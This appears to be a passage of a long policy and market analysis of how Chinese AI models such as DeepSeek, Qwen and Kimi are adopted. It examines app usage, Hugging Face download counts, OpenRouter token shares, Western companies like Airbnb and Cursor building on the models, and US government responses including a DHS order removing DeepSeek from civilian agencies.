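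ChatGPT gained about 134,000 daily users in South Korea during the week in which DeepSeek lost about 117,000. ChatGPT was already growing and many people probably used both, so these figures don't establish that people switched. The Asia Business Daily linked ChatGPT's growth to the suspension, noting that ChatGPT had passed two million weekly users in February, but it passed that mark in the week of February 3 to 9, before the suspension began.

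The ten-week suspension of downloads may still have done lasting damage. In late January DeepSeek had about 1.2 million South Korean users, second only to ChatGPT. By November, seven months after downloads resumed, ChatGPT, Perplexity and a local assistant called A.Dot held the top three places, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koreans' Favorite Generative AI Apps*. However, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found minimal use of DeepSeek in both South Korea and Israel, and attributed this to established alternatives that already met people's needs.

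Downloads also fell in China, where nobody had banned the app. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reported a drop of more than 72% from a monthly average of about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025. Use can grow even when downloads fall, though. Panto's *DeepSeek AI Statistics*, a software vendor's compilation, gives 34 million monthly users in China in January 2025 and 143 million in August. By May 2026 the number was 130 million, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). If those counts are comparable, the app kept most of its Chinese users but stopped growing, while the whole market grew by 85% in a year.

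Worldwide, the Chinese chatbots' share of website visits fell from 13% in February 2025 to about 6% in August. Much of that drop came from growth in visits to American sites. The Chinese chatbots received roughly 500 million of August's 8.2 billion visits, about a third fewer than at their February peak but more than three times as many as in December 2024. Bans on using the app on government equipment affect too few people to explain a fall of that size. In the United States, where several of these bans applied, the Chinese share rose from 0.4% in 2024 to 4.4% in 2025.

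Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and found low use in North America and Europe. Most places with bans had low use, but people there could also easily get ChatGPT, while American services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek did well. In many places DeepSeek was also the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft has a stake in the subject, since it sells competing products and has banned its own staff from using DeepSeek.

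Some of the missing users may have moved to other hosts. Website figures don't count them, so Wang and Siler-Evans think those figures underestimate the Chinese share. In August 2025 Chinese models had about 6% of website visits but roughly 16% of the tokens on OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly programmers. A programmer who disliked sending code to Hangzhou could use the same model through another host, but a student in Seoul who deleted the app in January is much less likely to have done that, and the fall in South Korea's daily count took two days.

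## Chinese open-weight models on Hugging Face

A programmer who deletes the DeepSeek app can still download DeepSeek's weights, usually from Hugging Face. The site publishes a download count for every model, and newspapers often cite these counts as evidence that the world is adopting Chinese AI. Chinese models lead in downloads, but the size of the lead depends heavily on which downloads are counted, and the public figures don't show where the downloaders live.

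### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting each file separately, the site counts requests for just one, usually a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. Much AI software sends a HEAD request each time it loads a model, to check for a newer version, so a model already on someone's computer can keep adding to its own download count. For GGUF, a format that people use to run models on their own computers, Hugging Face counts every file, so someone who copies a folder with ten GGUF files adds ten downloads.

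Automated requests inflate the count further. Programmers often set up tests that load a small model every time their software changes. One test that loads a model 200 times a day would add 73,000 downloads in a year.

The totals also contain errors. In June 2026 a user who recorded them daily noticed that some "all-time" totals were going down (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). The total for one small Qwen model fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 10%. Hugging Face's staff replied that they knew of the problem and were working on it. Errors of this size wouldn't change which country leads, but they are a good reason to ignore small differences.

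Hugging Face records the country each request comes from. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, Enterprise Plus customers can buy these records, but only for models they publish themselves. Alibaba could therefore find out how many of Qwen's downloads come from Germany, but an outside researcher could not. In download studies, "China's share" means the share of downloads that went to models whose developers are headquartered in China, so a download of Qwen in Ohio counts toward it.

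### How large the Chinese lead is

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses better data than the public download counts. Hugging Face gave the researchers figures that included at most one download per user, per model, per day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old models attract many automated requests. For instance, one popular program downloads an old Meta model as part of its tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

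Researchers found that, for models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. Most of the remaining downloads were not assigned to a country. Models uploaded by individuals who belonged to no organisation received 33.8%, and the researchers did not assign these people to countries, to protect their privacy. Another 23.8% went to international or online groups, some of which mainly convert other people's models into formats that are easier to run. One of these groups, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads. A download of its version of a Qwen model would apparently count for the group and not for China.

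*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives a much higher Chinese share, 41% of downloads in the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share as 36.5% and the period as February 2025 to February 2026. *The ATOM Report*, by Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, tracks about 1,500 language models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, cumulative downloads of the Chinese models on its list rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, and those of the American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. These increases work out to 62% of the year's downloads for Chinese models and 32% for American ones.

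| Source | Year ending | Downloads included | Chinese | American | Other or no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2025 | All kinds of models created within the year, with repeated downloads on the same day removed | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| Hugging Face | February 2026 | Not explained | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| *The ATOM Report* | March 2026 | About 1,500 language models, with repeated downloads left in | 62% | 32% | 6% |

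I think most of the difference between the 17% and 41% in the first two rows comes from the denominator, not from growth over six months. Downloads without a country make up 57.6% of those that Longpre and colleagues counted. Without them, the Chinese share is 40.3% and the American share is 37.3%, which is almost exactly what Hugging Face reported. The match could be partly luck, since the two one-year periods overlap by only about six months and Hugging Face doesn't explain its method. Hugging Face probably also counted older models, which are mostly American and would have held the Chinese share down while newer Chinese models were gaining.

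The 62% is higher mainly because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts. American developers made many of the most popular of those. Every model on Lambert and Brand's list also belongs to an organisation with a known headquarters, so every download is assigned to a country.

Chinese models received 8% more downloads than American models in the first estimate, 12% more in the second and nearly twice as many in the third. By Lambert and Brand's count, the French company Mistral led at first, then Meta's Llama models put the United States ahead, and the Chinese total passed the American one only in late July 2025.

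### Qwen's share and the small models

China's lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba's Qwen models. By March 2026, Qwen accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads in *The ATOM Report*. All other Chinese developers combined, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had about 208 million, far below the American total of 723 million.

Qwen has since widened its lead. In August 2026, CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), reprinted from the newspaper China Daily, reported about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads for Qwen that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

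Reports of the same news also gave a larger number, 3 billion downloads, but they disagree about what it covers. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, said it was the total for the past six months. The China Daily article said it was the total to date across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. China Daily's version fits the other figures better. Lambert and Brand's data suggest that Qwen had roughly 700 million downloads on Hugging Face before 2026. Adding the 2.045 billion gives about 2.75 billion, which leaves a few hundred million for other platforms. Rai's version would require about a billion downloads from other platforms in half a year.

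Most of the downloads are of small models, as measured by number of parameters. The largest Chinese models have more than a trillion parameters. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax, Nvidia, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

The pattern is even stronger across the whole site. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's report on the first part of 2026, reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. One tiny model that helps software search through text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three quarters as many as the whole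 Qwen family had in 2026.

According to Hugging Face, people use models with a few hundred million parameters for tasks such as search, tagging and document processing. Models with a few billion parameters can also write code and hold a conversation, though much less well than the largest ones. So the typical download of a Chinese model is probably a small component that someone builds into other software or loads for a test. People who tell pollsters they distrust Chinese models are more likely to be thinking of a chatbot.

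American models do better among some of the larger sizes. By May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, more than six times as many as any other model with 100 to 250 billion parameters. Above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek alone had 47% of the downloads.

Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of its size at the same age, so that new models aren't at a disadvantage. For example, they divide a model's downloads after 180 days by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class after 180 days. A score above 1 means that the model is in the top ten. At 180 days, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand followed them. The gap is consistent with developers preferring an American model whenever a good one is available, but OpenAI's fame could also explain it.

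### Derivatives

Making a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that somebody deliberately chose it. Lambert and Brand count a derivative if its page lists one of their 1,500 models as its parent and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that only change the file format, such as GGUF conversions. By this measure, the Chinese share of new derivatives reached 70% in February 2026, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

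The 70% figure covers one month, and Qwen accounted for 69 of those 70 percentage points. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models that month, which may have raised the number. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share since May 2025 as 40% or more and slowly growing. Even 40% is far ahead of Meta's and Google's models, which had about 10% each.

Reports of the total number of Qwen derivatives vary widely:

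- In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if one includes every model with a Qwen tag.
- Its August report gave 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models.
- Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000, Rai reported.

Alibaba probably used a looser definition or included other websites. Hugging Face's own figures don't quite agree either. The rise from about 113,000 in mid-March to 151,448 in mid-August averages roughly 255 new Qwen derivatives a day, but the August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives about 180 to 210. The March count may already have been some weeks old when Hugging Face published it, or the two reports may have used different counting methods.

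Many derivatives take little work to make. The site had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen's team had made only 54. If the total of 151,448 derivatives includes these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it. A conversion lets more people run the model but barely changes its behaviour, whereas fine-tuning may change its answers.

Developers have practical reasons to start from Qwen. The AI Wire lists frequent releases, models of many sizes and a permissive licence. Companies need a licence that lets them sell what they build. According to CCPIT, none of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters in Hugging Face's August report was limited to non-commercial use.

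### Tokens on OpenRouter

Download counts don't show how much a model is used afterwards, but OpenRouter can measure this in tokens. It supplied *The ATOM Report* with monthly figures for the ten most used open models. Chinese models' share of those tokens had reached 72.7% by January 2026.

A company's share of tokens among the top ten models can change quickly. Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for phones, released a model in December 2025 that had 27.2% of the tokens by January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because none of its models was in the top ten, though some customers may well have been using Llama.

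The 72.7% leaves out closed models. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) reported on an OpenRouter study of 100 trillion tokens from all its traffic, in which closed models had about 70% of the tokens. Chinese open models averaged 13% over 2025, up from 1.2% in late 2024, and peaked at nearly 30%. So in the same year Chinese models could have most of the open-model traffic but only about an eighth of all traffic.

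A year later, Chinese models had more than half of all traffic on OpenRouter. In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, the service processed 210 trillion tokens, and six Chinese models among the top nine accounted for 111.16 trillion (53%), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The three American models in the top nine accounted for 19.21 trillion (9%), according to Liu Xiaojie's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026), a longer Chinese version of the story. The remaining 38% went to models outside the top nine, some of them presumably Chinese too. These figures cover Chinese models whether or not their weights are public.

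In one week of November 2025, OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens, and only one of its top nine models was Chinese. A year later, a single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion tokens in a week, about nine times the platform's total for the earlier week.

Customers still spend more on American models for many tasks, and Anthropic's Claude models took the largest share of spending in most of the categories that OpenRouter tracks. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on coding and the most used DeepSeek model received 5.2%, although that DeepSeek model processed more than three times as many tokens overall as the three leading American models combined. Customers seem to send large volumes of cheap work to Chinese models and pay more for American ones where quality matters most.

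Liu Xiaojie warns against treating OpenRouter as the world market. Its figures miss requests that customers send directly to a developer, as well as use through cloud platforms, private copies and consumer apps. Large companies that use Claude or ChatGPT often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so that traffic is missing. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because they thought it was skewed towards models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. The 53% is therefore likely to be well above the Chinese share of all AI use. The weekly totals also don't separate customers by country.

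### Which researchers use Qwen

Scientific papers name the model used and usually the authors' institutions, so they are better evidence than downloads of who the users are. Dunivin found 16,125 papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of them, Llama in 8.6%, and OpenAI's GPT models in 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

Use of Chinese models has also grown outside Chinese institutions. Among papers whose first and last authors had no visible link to China, the adjusted share that used a Chinese open-weight model rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026. Dunivin also found that the share rose from 0.6% to 15.4% for authors with Chinese names who worked outside China. That figure is less certain because identifying people by name is error-prone.

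The table below combines these rates with each group's share of the 2026 papers to show roughly where Chinese open-weight models would appear in 1,000 papers.

| First or last author | Papers | Share using a Chinese open-weight model | Papers using one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 248 | 37.1% | 92 |
| Chinese name, institution elsewhere | 141 | 15.4% | 22 |
| No visible link to China | 611 | 9.2% | 56 |
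| All | 1,000 | 17.0% | 170 |

On this estimate, 78 of the 170 papers (46%) came from outside Chinese institutions. The true share is probably lower. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. Among that year's papers that used open-weight models, the country was missing more often when the authors had Chinese names, and many of those authors probably work in China.

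The study also doesn't divide the third group by country. The group includes Indian and Brazilian researchers as well as American and German ones, so the 9.2% figure doesn't describe Western researchers alone. It does suggest that researchers outside China usually choose other models, and roughly 72% of the group used a closed model.

### Use in Western countries

Most American models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire. The organisations that made them chose Chinese models deliberately, since they could have started from gpt-oss-120b or an older Llama model. But few organisations develop models that large, and the finding doesn't cover the thousands of companies that use small ones.

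The download totals don't show where the downloads came from. Many of Qwen's 2 billion downloads in 2026 could have come from Europe and North America, or most could have come from Asia and from automated tests. Hugging Face observes that people typically use models most in the regions where developers made them, since those models tend to suit local languages and needs. If that holds for Chinese models, their share of downloads by Americans and Europeans is lower than the worldwide 41%, perhaps much lower.

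Download counts can also understate Western use. When an American cloud company downloads DeepSeek's weights and serves them to thousands of customers, Hugging Face may record a single download. Surveys of companies or the hosts' sales records would measure that use better. Hugging Face could at least publish the number of Qwen downloads from each country, since its servers already record where each request comes from.

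## Western companies that build on Chinese models

Hugging Face counts downloads of Chinese models but doesn't track how companies use them. Two US House committees asked three American companies about this in 2026, writing to the home-rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in April, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results on November 20 in a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The two Republican chairmen want American companies to rely less on Chinese models, so the companies' own answers are better evidence than the chairmen's conclusions.

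The table adds Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency.

| Company | Chinese model | Who runs it | What it does | How the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen, customised | US-based service providers | Answers guests and hosts, summarises support cases and calls | The chief executive mentioned it in October 2025 |
| Cursor | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, retrained as Composer 2 | Fireworks AI, an American host | Writes code | A programmer discovered it within hours of the launch |
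| DoorDash | Several, including Kimi | No host named | Some tasks in an internal system | A co-founder mentioned it |
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen, "substantially retrained" | Thomson Reuters | No task named | A spokesperson told Reuters |

### What the companies do with the models

Airbnb uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A second Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no agreement with Alibaba and has paid it nothing. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) gives this remark as the main reason for the House Republican investigation.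 Airbnb did not hide its use of Qwen, but guests would have needed to follow business news to know about it.

A year later, Airbnb sounded more cautious, telling Reuters in a statement that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Both statements could be true if Chesky meant the customer-service agent and the later statement covered all of Airbnb's AI use. But Airbnb may also have chosen its words more carefully after seven months of a congressional investigation.

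DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried models from six or more Chinese laboratories, according to IANS. The company had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and put them to "non-trivial" use, meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, so total spending could be as little as $125,000, though it could also be many times higher.

Of these companies' customers, Cursor's had the least chance of knowing they were using a Chinese model. On the day Composer 2 came out, a programmer called Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that records outgoing requests and found the Kimi model's name in one of them, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss", according to eWeek. Cursor has since been open about using Kimi. In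 *A technical report on Composer 2*, posted on Cursor's site, Rush names Kimi K2.5 in the opening lines and thanks its developers.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that, according to Cursor employee Lee Robinson, about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so by Robinson's figure Cursor did most of that work itself. But the share of computing doesn't measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains in Composer 2, which a customer who distrusts Moonshot would want to know.

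### Price, quality and control

Airbnb reportedly chose Qwen over American models to save money and get faster answers, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. If a Chinese model saved one cent on each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries, the company would save about $1.2 million a year.

Coding tools show the price difference more directly, because their makers publish prices. Suppose a model reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 50,000 to fix a bug. The table uses list prices per million tokens. Cursor's prices are for Composer 2.5, which, like its predecessor, Composer 2, is built on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The American prices are from The Decoder in March 2026, and both companies have released newer models since.

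| Model | Price to read | Price to write | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $1.13 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.75 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $11.25 |

Cursor's Composer costs a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 and a tenth as much as Claude. These comparisons leave out the discount for text that a model rereads shortly after first reading it, which happens constantly in coding. Cursor's discount is 60%, and a competitor with a larger one would narrow the price difference.

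The saving over Claude is about $10, or eight minutes of a programmer's time at $75 an hour, so a mistake by the cheaper model that takes ten minutes to find would cancel it. Quality therefore matters more than it would appear from prices alone, which may be why OpenRouter's customers still spend more on Claude for coding. On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Cursor wrote the test from its engineers' real work and also sells Composer 2, so an independent test would be more convincing.

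Cursor seems to have chosen Kimi on quality as well as price. Cursor says its researchers compared candidate base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, knew programming, and kept track of changing information. The researchers also considered how efficiently each model would run. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them at a time, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

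Cursor had a commercial reason too. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while reselling their models, so they can use their prices to put pressure on it. An open-weight model gives Cursor an alternative that the developer cannot withdraw. Cursor has also arranged to train on the computers of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which later bought Anysphere. When it announced that partnership, Cursor said a shortage of computing power had held back its training. With enough computing power, Cursor might not need another company's base model.

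Of the reasons for building on Chinese models, control over data contrasts most with the polls. Thomson Reuters runs Qwen on its own machines, which it could not do with the strongest American models. A company that doesn't trust any AI provider with its data may therefore choose a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters also said it had retrained Qwen to meet its standards of safety, accuracy and neutrality, which requires access to the weights.

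American open-weight models would offer the same control, and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI all publish some. But the best American one placed tenth in the most recent independent ranking the committees looked at, behind six Chinese models. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz argued in March that age was part of the problem, because leading American open models were eight months old on average and Chinese ones seven weeks. Tunguz invests in software companies and has an interest in cheap models, and the averages will have changed since March. The committees' chairmen took much the same view in their July letter to DoorDash, which appears in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They accepted that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and greater scope for customisation.

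### Company rules on Chinese models

Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers of its Azure cloud in January 2025, but it did not let its own employees use DeepSeek's app. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing that May that the company barred the app because employees' data could end up in China and Chinese propaganda could shape the answers.

Microsoft's position is mostly consistent, though it looks hypocritical. Hosting R1 on Azure fully addresses the first of Smith's two reasons but not the second, because any slant that DeepSeek trained into the weights remains. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful effects, so he evidently understood that hosting alone was not enough. Only tests of the model can show whether the alteration worked.

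Airbnb applies a similar rule to itself. It said it uses Chinese models only through "approved US-based service providers", which keep its data and operations separate. Thomson Reuters goes further and runs Qwen on its own infrastructure. DoorDash's list of authorised models includes 25 Chinese families. All four companies accept Chinese weights but worry about who runs them. More than half of the willing respondents in the Artificial Analysis survey set the same condition.

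A company could reasonably go further and bar the weights too. Moolenaar, the chairman of the China committee, argues that risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. He is right that self-hosting doesn't remove a backdoor or a political slant. Companies that sell to the US government have another reason for caution, since their contracts may restrict Chinese models.

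A ban on weights is much harder to enforce than a ban on an app. An IT department can quickly block DeepSeek's website. But a bank that had barred all Chinese models in March 2026, and whose programmers used Cursor, would have broken its own rule when Composer 2 launched, without anyone there knowing. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" for this, a list of the models behind a product. It would help only if suppliers knew and reported which models their own suppliers had used.

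### How much companies use Chinese models

Spending, the usual measure of business demand, understates Western companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, so a survey that asked companies which AI developers they paid would record no Chinese use at either, even though Airbnb's Qwen models handle hundreds of thousands of items a day. The money spent on running the models goes to American cloud companies and looks like any other computing bill.

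The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The claim that it is hard to track is well supported. As evidence of wide use, the committees cite Chinese models' 41% share of Hugging Face downloads, and Reuters pointed out that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, but neither figure is specific to American companies.

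Three companies cannot represent the rest of the economy. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and they wrote to companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. A better estimate would start from a random sample of companies and ask each which models it runs, as well as which it buys. Cloud companies could answer faster because they know which models their customers use.

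### Restrictions the administration weighed in July

Kimi K3's launch on July 17, 2026, revived an argument inside the Trump administration about whether American companies should use such models at all. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios on several measures that officials had considered:

- In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.
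- That summer it also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered warning businesses about the models' risks.
- An executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them.

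Officials who feared the effect on innovation blocked the draft rules. Some of those officials have since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, while advocates of tougher security measures have gained influence. One of Axios's sources described the new approach of government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List status, and public pressure on companies as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

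The US Entity List would probably do less to keep Western companies from using Chinese models than its reputation suggests. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Amazon still added Zhipu's models to its cloud in February 2026. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company, but it does not by itself stop them from downloading what the company gives away.

The liability order might even have backfired. It would have raised costs for hosts such as Amazon. Some customers would have switched to an American model, as officials hoped, but others might have gone to the Chinese developer's own paid interface, which sends their data abroad.

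David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, objected to the whole effort. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to remove their open-source competitors. Axios's sources said that large AI companies or their allies had proposed limits on open models every few months, which gives his suspicion some support. This doesn't settle the security question, because companies with a selfish motive can still be right about the risk.

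Ma Jihua, a Chinese analyst quoted in the state-run *Global Times*, called American companies' adoption of Chinese models a natural market choice and thought that Washington could not enforce restrictions (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). A state outlet can be expected to publish this view, but the Cursor launch showed that enforcement is a real problem. In the same week, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), a Chinese model helped contain a cyber incident involving OpenAI, an awkward example for supporters of restrictions.

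### The plan to make companies disclose

In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed the idea as a way to discourage use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters called it a "name and shame" campaign.

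The plan addresses one explanation for the gap between polls and use, which is that people who distrust Chinese models rarely get to decide whether to use them. An Airbnb guest who distrusts Alibaba can't act on that distrust if she doesn't know that Alibaba's Qwen is answering her. With a notice, she could complain or book elsewhere, and Airbnb would have to weigh the loss of her business against its savings from using Qwen.

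For that to happen, customers have to read the notice and care enough to leave. If the 16% of Americans who distrust DeepSeek is a rough guide, a hypothetical company with a million customers might have 160,000 who would mind. If one in twenty of them saw the notice and one in ten of those left, the company would lose 800 customers, or 0.08%. Few companies would give up a model at a tenth of the price to keep them. The estimate could be too low for a bank or a hospital, where people have more to hide. But it fits the earlier evidence that most people who told Public First they distrusted American models knowingly used them anyway.

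Pressure would more likely come from journalists, members of Congress and large business customers, who do read notices. A bank can cancel a contract that brings in more revenue than thousands of individual users. Airbnb's careful statement suggests that attention from Washington already affects what companies say, but there isn't yet evidence that it affects which models they use.

The case for disclosure is strong when buyers have no other way to know which model a product is built on. Cursor did not disclose its product's origin to paying customers, some of whom may have had rules against using Chinese models. Disclosure also lets buyers decide for themselves, and if researchers found a backdoor in a version of Qwen, a public record would show who needed to act. Moolenaar welcomed the idea as an important step in managing the risks.

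A notice reading "This company uses Chinese AI" would not distinguish a company that sends customers' messages to Hangzhou from one that runs a retrained Qwen on its own machines. Many readers would assume the former, so the notice would hurt careful companies along with careless ones. A notice naming the model, the host and the task would be fairer and more useful. The government would also have to decide what counts as use. DoorDash's $5,000 threshold is one answer. Without a threshold, a company might have to report every small Qwen model inside software it bought, and readers would learn very little from such a long list.

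Disclosure could also backfire. If the notices showed that Airbnb, DoorDash and a news agency's owner all use Chinese models, a hesitant manager might conclude that the models are safe enough. The government would have to explain its own use of one too, since Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen's 12 recommendations go beyond notices. They include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

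DoorDash's answers don't fit the comparison with radios on rural masts well. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The comparison is stronger for companies that have spent months retraining a Chinese model, as Cursor has. They would also need newer versions, and the committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Building a good American open model would address that dependence better than a notice would, because companies would have something to switch to.

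Reuters could not establish in November whether the disclosure idea was gaining support within the administration or whether officials would begin a formal rulemaking on it. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had adopted it.

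## The US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

While officials argued over what to ask of private companies, the US government had already ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the order on October 20, 2026, almost three months after issuing it. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, dates it to July 24, and Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also places it in July. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates it to June 26, which is probably a mistake.

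The device bans of 2025 mostly targeted DeepSeek's app. This order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which includes at least some derivatives. How many it includes depends on the meaning of that phrase, which is hard to apply.

### The 2018 law

DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows one official to exclude a supplier from many agencies at once. Before that order, each agency had mostly decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek, as the Commerce Department did.

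The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, first reviews a supplier and recommends what to do. One of three officials can then issue an order: the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the Pentagon and most national security systems, or the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold their most closely guarded material. In DeepSeek's case, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order after reviewing the council's recommendation and evidence.

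Federal purchasing rules list the factors relevant to supply-chain risk. The version published by the Department of Energy (2026) includes a product's access to data and foreign control of its supplier. Foreign control can mean foreign ownership or the "legal regime" of the country where the supplier is based. Any company headquartered in China would raise concern because of the legal regime, however well the company behaved.

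The law has only recently been enforced. The first order under it concerned Acronis, which makes backup and security software. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide from the law firm PilieroMazza, used that order to explain to contractors what they now had to do.

### What agencies have to do

Civilian agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from their purchasing, including from online marketplaces and lists of approved products. They must also remove DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products and the third-party products described above from their systems "immediately", or ask for an exception. Until they finish, Mullin encourages them to monitor network traffic and to log and flag anything unusual.

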